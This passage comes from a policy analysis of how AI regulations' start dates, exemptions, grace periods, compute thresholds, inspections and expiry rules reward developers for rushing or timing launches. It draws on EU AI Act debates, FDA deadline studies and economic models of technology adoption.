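Later work supports at least part of the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), found that decisions piled up just before the FDA's deadlines. But *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputes the 2012 study's results on drug safety. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also replied to the 2008 study, so the disagreement was partly between the agency and its critics.

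Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surged before less formal deadlines, such as the end of a month, the end of the year in December and major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. The timing of a holiday is unrelated to how complicated a drug is, so it is harder to attribute the whole pattern to difficult cases. But regulators choose which applications to finish before a holiday, and that choice could explain some of the difference.

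An AI evaluator with a two-month limit could face the same temptation to rush its tests, and so miss problems that take longer to appear. If the FDA misses its target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides, but under OpenAI's proposal a developer could release its model as soon as CAISI's time ran out.

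## Designing dates and exemptions that reward timing less

In the release-date example, developers move twenty launches to late December because an exemption saves each of them an expected $16 million. Legislators can make the exemption worth less, or leave developers too little time to qualify for it. They can also reduce the reward for timing around thresholds, reviews and expiry dates. Governments have tried some of these remedies, but nobody has measured how well they work on AI developers.

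### Less notice, or an earlier cutoff

Shortening the notice helps only if it leaves developers too little time to hurry. No launch in the example moves by more than four months, so cutting the notice from 22 months to 12 would change little. Truck buyers also rushed only in the last seven months before the 2007 engine standard. Cutting the notice to one month would have more effect. If that made hurrying four times as expensive, the cutoff would fall from four months to two and ten launches would move.

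A rule that takes effect without notice can still cause a rush if people expect it. Chinese companies placed huge orders for Nvidia's H20 chips before the overnight restriction, although the sudden restriction kept most of those chips from reaching them.

Legislators can also give long notice but set an early cutoff for the exemption, as governments sometimes do in tax law. In July 2024 the British government announced that it would charge value-added tax on private school fees from January 2025. The tax also applied to fees for terms from January onwards that parents paid after the announcement, so they could no longer avoid it by paying in advance. The imagined country could similarly exempt only models already on the market in March 2030, when the government announced the testing rule. Developers would still have until January 2032 to prepare, but launching a model in December 2031 would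 not exempt it.

Companies may object that such a cutoff is retroactive. It is only mildly so, since nobody is punished for selling a model in 2031 and the model only has to comply from 2032. But a company may have invested because the law then allowed its product, and EU courts sometimes protect such "legitimate expectations".

A bigger problem is that the announced rule may change before it becomes law. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, notes that the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so a developer releasing one in early 2022 could not have known what the Act would require. Setting the cutoff at the law's adoption would avoid most of this uncertainty but give developers time to rush out models while legislators debated.

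An early cutoff can also move the rush to before the announcement. Some British parents paid years of private school fees in advance before July 2024, because the Labour Party had promised in its election campaign to tax those fees.

### Exemptions that end

A grace period reduces the reward for hurrying without changing the notice. For the model that stays on sale for four years, cutting the grace period from two years to six months reduces g, the share of compliance costs that the developer avoids, from 0.5 to 0.125. The expected saving falls from $16 million to $4 million. The cutoff becomes

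n* = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.125 × 40 / 2) = 2 months

Developers now move ten launches instead of twenty. The models they rush out are exempt for a total of 60 months after the rule starts, compared with 480 under the two-year grace period.

The EU's four-month grace period for marking AI-generated content is an example. Two parliamentary committees had proposed only three months, according to Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for 12 months, and wanted the grace period to also cover companies that use generative systems made by others.

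Legislators can also apply basic duties to existing systems at once and allow more time only for the difficult ones. AKOS notes that the extra time for marking did not extend to the Act's other transparency duties, such as those for companies that use AI to make deepfakes. California similarly applied its safety-framework duty to old models from the start. This approach works best if the immediate duties include the safeguards that reduce danger most. In the earlier hazard example, permanently losing a safeguard added four times as much risk as launching early.

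Ending an exemption can be expensive for products that are slow to change. DIGITALEUROPE defends the exemption for high-risk systems partly because some products have long design, certification and production cycles. A manufacturer might withdraw a working medical scanner rather than certify it again, and hospitals would then have to replace it early. Legislators could allow several years for scanners and six months for chatbots. But a grace period longer than a product's useful life rewards rushing to release it before the cutoff date as much as a permanent exemption does.

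### Why the EU chose fixed dates

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties start only after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available. Duties on uses such as hiring would start six months after that decision, and duties on AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the Commission made no decision, the first group of duties would start on 2 December 2027 and the second on 2 August 2028.

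The proposal would have done little to prevent a rush. The hiring-software vendor in the earlier example would bring its launch forward by at most 5.7 months, so it could have waited for the Commission's decision and still had time to launch before the duties began. The proposal was meant to keep duties from starting before companies knew how to meet them. It might also have given companies a reason to delay the standards, which industry experts help write, though the latest possible start dates would have limited what they could gain.

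In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also supported definite deadlines but wanted guidance at least six months before the duties began. DIGITALEUROPE considered linking the dates to standards sound in principle but objected that the dates would depend on the Commission's judgement. It added that companies typically need at least 12 months to build finished standards into their products and procedures, twice the notice proposed for hiring software.

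The parliamentary committees rejected the conditional start by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). A Parliament spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that negotiators hoped fixed dates would bring clarity and predictability. The final law made the Commission's two latest dates the start dates.

Fixed dates gave companies more certainty but ruled out an earlier start. Without them, if the standards had been ready in January 2027, the European Commission could have started the hiring duties that July, five months earlier than the final law does. The fixed dates also don't guarantee that companies will have guidance in time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first duties begin. If the standards are late again,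 companies will have a good argument for another postponement.

A fixed date can also rush legislators. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the approaching August 2026 deadline pushed legislators to accept the whole package of amendments quickly, and asked them to pass the delay separately. Legislators adopted the package in less than eight months, whereas EU laws took about 20 months on average between 2019 and 2024.

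### The case for long notice

Many companies need notice for ordinary reasons. They have to hire staff, change their products and find outside assessors. If they must comply before the standards are ready, they may build the wrong controls and have to replace them. Regulators need time too. DIGITALEUROPE reports that several national authorities did not expect to be able to fully enforce the high-risk rules before 2027.

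Long notice makes compliance cheaper, which reduces the reward for avoiding it, but it also makes hurrying cheaper. Suppose compliance costs $60 million and c is $4 million with short notice, and long notice reduces these to $40 million and $2 million. Every developer that complies in full then saves $20 million, while the cutoff rises only from 3.5 to 4 months with the two-year grace period and from 1.7 to 2 months with the six-month one.

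On these numbers, shortening the exemption prevents much more rushing than shortening the notice, and it leaves companies time to prepare. Short notice is more useful when the hazardous act, such as publishing a model's weights, takes only days and is irreversible.

### Duties without a sudden jump

In the earlier compute-threshold example, all the duties began at once and cost $8 million, so developers shrank any run planned at up to 1.49 times the threshold to avoid them. Suppose the cost instead rises from nothing at the threshold to $8 million at ten times the threshold, increasing by the same amount each time compute doubles. Developers would then shrink a run to the threshold only if they had planned it at no more than about 4 per cent above. They would shrink larger runs by about 3 per cent, and a typical developer would delay crossing the threshold by nine days instead of three and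 a half months.

Raising duties gradually weakens protection just above the threshold. A run at 1.5 times the threshold would bring duties worth only $1.4 million. Legislators could keep the full duties at the threshold by starting the rise at a tenth of it, but they would then regulate many smaller developers. A regulator can require more weeks of testing for larger models, but a duty to report serious incidents is hard to impose in part.

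The EU's 2026 amendment extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones, so that a growing company doesn't face the full rules as soon as it leaves the smaller category. Nobody has yet measured whether this changes how companies behave. The best evidence for increasing obligations gradually comes from income tax. In Pakistan, tax bills jumped sharply at certain income levels, which led people to keep their incomes just below those levels.

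### Surprise reviews and gradual endings

Unpredictable inspections would make it harder for developers to schedule experiments between reviews. If inspectors come at random, on average once a year, any five-month experiment has about a 34 per cent chance of overlapping a visit, whenever it starts. Two visits a year would raise the chance to 57 per cent. However, the inspections would disrupt work and give more outsiders access to sensitive research.

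The EU's AI Office now has some of these powers. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices, and EU product law allows unannounced visits. But the new inspection powers cover only AI systems on the EU market, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. They also apply only to premises inside the EU, so inspectors could not use them to examine an experiment in a San Francisco laboratory.

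Events such as a serious incident or the start of a very large training run can also trigger a review. A developer can't schedule its work around such a review, but it may delay reporting the event.

Legislators can make renewal the default for rules that expire, so that a rule continues unless they vote to end it. In the earlier example, a developer would hold back a finished model for up to five months if there was an even chance that the testing rule would lapse. If default renewal reduced that chance to 10 per cent, the developer would wait at most one month. Default renewal might also have prevented the slump in American wind power in 2013, which followed a last-minute renewal. The drawback is that a bad rule can survive because nobody gets round to repealing it, and a scheduled review helps only if legislators act on its findings.

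Regulators can lift a temporary cap on training compute in stages. Suppose a cap holds a developer at its current level of compute for two years, while the compute available to it quadruples every year. If the cap then ended all at once, the developer could immediately train a model with 16 times the capped amount. If the cap instead doubled every three months, it would keep limiting the developer for another two years, and no single increase would be more than a doubling. Regulators would have time to examine each larger generation of models, but useful models would also arrive later.

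### Restricting first and relaxing with knowledge

Most AI laws leave developers fairly free at first and become stricter later, which makes rushing worthwhile. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the opposite order. In its model, a new technology can spread through every sector of an economy and makes output grow faster, but it may lead to a disaster. If one happens, some sectors can't go back to the old technology. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more confident that it isn't with each year that passes without one.

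In one example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate benefit exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. Adoption therefore starts in the least dangerous sectors and usually accelerates later. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

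If the technology adds 1.8 points instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman get this result because they assume that a more capable technology does proportionately more damage, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. But when the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

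In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is a sector-specific tax on its use that rises with the technology's capabilities and falls as people become more confident that it is safe. At the start of the 40-year example, the tax would fall by about 1.4 per cent a year. A falling tax gives companies a reason to wait, and because it changes smoothly, it doesn't reward acting just before or after a particular date. Another remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Companies would prepare for that date, but they couldn't escape the ban by launching early.

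Starting with strict rules and relaxing them later works only if the first restrictions arrive early. Announcing in 2030 that strict rules will begin in 2032 and relax from 2035 would still encourage developers to launch in 2031.

### A speed limit that changes

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider learning about a technology both by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. Using it more is risky because society can't undo the increase, while waiting delays the benefits. They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts future caps as it learns. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

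The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately, and the company may gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Roughly, a company with these incentives slows down voluntarily only when it has seen a reason for caution that should also worry everyone else. The regulator can therefore let the company go slower and only needs to stop it from going faster.

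They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly be better. Developers who expect a government to abandon its rules have reason to gamble on a postponement. A limit that the government still wants to enforce later should discourage such gambles, but the model leaves out the elections and lobbying that real governments also face.

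A speed limit would also need a start date, and developers might scale up just before it. They would gain less lasting advantage from doing so if the cap followed the same fixed path for everyone, instead of allowing each developer a certain increase from its own starting level. A developer that had scaled past the cap before the start date would then have to wait for the cap to reach its level before scaling further.

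The model has only one company, so it leaves out races between rivals. It also takes the regulator's information at each stage as given. In practice, a developer whose cap depended on test results would have a reason to hide bad ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that AI may still be some way from needing such a limit, and they leave open who should set it.

### Learning by using AI

The case for early restrictions looks weaker if people discover AI's harms mainly by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate regardless of how many sectors adopt AI, because people can recognise many misuses before it is widespread. Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the case for early restrictions depends heavily on this assumption.

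Gans uses a model with two periods. A regulator decides how much AI use to allow in the first, and may learn whether AI is harmful before the second. The table uses invented numbers for this model: AI brings a benefit of 1, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first, and laboratory tests detect a real harm half the time. The more people use AI, the more likely the regulator is to learn from that use whether it is harmful.

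| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, AI can be withdrawn | Learning from use, AI can't be withdrawn | Learning in the laboratory, AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | 69% of full use | No use yet |
| 28% | No use | Full use | 42% of full use | No use yet |

If AI has a 28 per cent chance of causing harm, it isn't worth using unless the regulator can learn whether it is harmful. Full use becomes worthwhile if the regulator can learn from that use and then withdraw AI, because harm seen in the first period can be prevented in the second. If the regulator can't withdraw AI, it should allow less use. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, it should wait for the results before allowing use.

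Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a chatbot that writes essays might make students less motivated or give them new ways to learn, and a short test would not show which effect was larger. This is a good argument for allowing some use early, but a much weaker one for publishing weights, which nobody can withdraw, or for risking a catastrophe that leaves no later chance to apply the lesson.

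The chance to learn from new releases doesn't justify a rush before a deadline. A regulator learns little from 25 launches in one month if it can't follow them all, and even less if exempt developers don't have to report incidents. A permanent exemption also removes part of the benefit of learning, because the regulator may discover a harm but be unable to apply the new rules to the models causing it.

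Controlled trials can provide some of the same knowledge with less risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on how much a company may experiment.

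### The choices compared

| Design choice | Incentive it reduces | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short notice | Rushing a planned launch | Errors and poor compliance | Mixed; buyers who expected chip controls stockpiled anyway |
| Exemption cutoff at announcement | Launching early to qualify | Unclear duties; a rush before the announcement | Used in tax law; effect on AI unmeasured |
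| Short grace period | Launching early to qualify | Upgrades or withdrawal of old products | Clear in the model; used in the EU, effect unmeasured |
| Basic duties at once | Avoiding safeguards by launching early | Less time to adapt old systems | In force in the EU and California; effect unmeasured |
| Start tied to standards | Little effect on rushing | Uncertain dates | Proposed in the EU but never tried |
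| Gradual duties | Staying just below a threshold | Weak duties near the line, or more firms covered | Good for income tax; untested for AI |
| Surprise or event-based reviews | Working between reviews | Disruption; reliance on reporting | Simple arithmetic; untested for AI |
| Renewal by default | Waiting for a rule to expire | Outdated rules survive | Indirect, from US wind power |
| Staged relaxation or adaptive speed limit | A burst of activity when a cap ends | Slower benefits; a well-informed regulator | Theory only |
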